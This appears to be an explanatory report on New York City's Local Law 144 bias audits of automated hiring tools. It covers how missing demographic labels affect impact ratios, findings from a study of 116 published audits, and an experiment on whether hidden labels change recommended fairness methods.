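New York City's Local Law 144 prohibits employers from using an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotion unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces it. *Bias Audit*, a section of the Rules of the City of New York, requires the audit to include selection rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, along with each group's *impact ratio*, which is its selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. For tools that score candidates, the share of each group scoring above the median replaces the selection rate.

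The audit must also state how many people the calculations leave out because their category is unknown. The department added this requirement after public comments on an earlier draft, according to DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). The employer must publish the number in its summary of results. Auditors may leave out the impact ratio of a known category that makes up less than 2% of the data, but they must justify the omission and still publish the category's size and selection rate.

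The rules do not require audits to report the selection rate of people in the unknown category. In the rules' own worked example, the tool selected 48% of men and 47% of women, and a note lists 250 people with an unknown sex or race. Even if all 250 lacked a recorded sex, the ratio of the two selection rates could not fall below 0.8, whatever their sex and whether or not the tool selected them. The result for race could change much more. The example reports an impact ratio of 0.84 for Black candidates, which would fall to 0.51 if all 250 were Black and the tool rejected them all. The note also gives no separate counts for unknown sex and unknown race.

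Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected 116 audits that employers and vendors had published under the law by early November 2024. Of these, 83% were missing the sex or race of some applicants, and several lacked data for far more people than they included. One auditor said that tools had "passed" even when most applicants' demographic data were missing.

Gerchick and colleagues also calculated how far the missing data could change each impact ratio. If everyone with missing data belonged to the group in question, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. If they had the same mix of groups as the other applicants, 28% could be below 0.8. Both calculations allow for the tool having rejected every applicant with missing data, so they don't measure how many tools actually fall below 0.8. Publishing how many applicants in the unknown category were selected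 would rule out many of the possible ratios.

DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guidance document, prohibits imputed or inferred demographic data in these audits, so auditors cannot use a proxy to fill the gap. If an employer has too few records, the auditor may use other employers' records or test data. The guidance describes the required calculations as a minimum and lets auditors explain their data further, so it appears that they could also report a worst-case range. The law requires no particular action in response to the results, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

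### Whether missing labels change the recommended method

Some audits also recommend a method for making a model fairer. In the test described earlier, Tomar hid race and sex labels to see whether the recommendation changed. The test covered four tasks, such as predicting income, and the audit chose between an ordinary model and four methods meant to make it fairer.

Hiding labels changed the recommendation in 37.3% of 22,400 comparisons, and a rerun with complete labels changed it in 53.8%, so these recommendations can be unstable even with complete data. But each rerun drew different rows from the census files, while the comparisons with hidden labels kept the same rows, so the two percentages do not separate the effect of missing labels from the effect of new data.

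| Labels available to the methods | Recommendation changed |
|---|---|
| 80% | 20.1% |
| 50% | 33.0% |
| 20% | 40.7% |
| 10% | 43.4% |
| None | 60.2% |

The last row overstates the effect. Without any labels, two of the methods produced the same predictions as the ordinary model, and the audit broke ties alphabetically. Counting identical models as one reduced the figure to 43.7%.

Tomar proposes nine items that every such audit should report, including how many records lack labels, whether the chance of a missing label depends on the group, and how often the recommendation changes when the auditor reruns the audit with complete labels. Tomar has not yet tested the list with regulators or other readers.

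Tomar measured fairness using the complete labels, so the benchmark does not show that a disparity measured only among people who disclosed is accurate. Tomar also tested only one MNAR pattern, in which the largest combination of race and sex kept four times the share of labels that other combinations kept.
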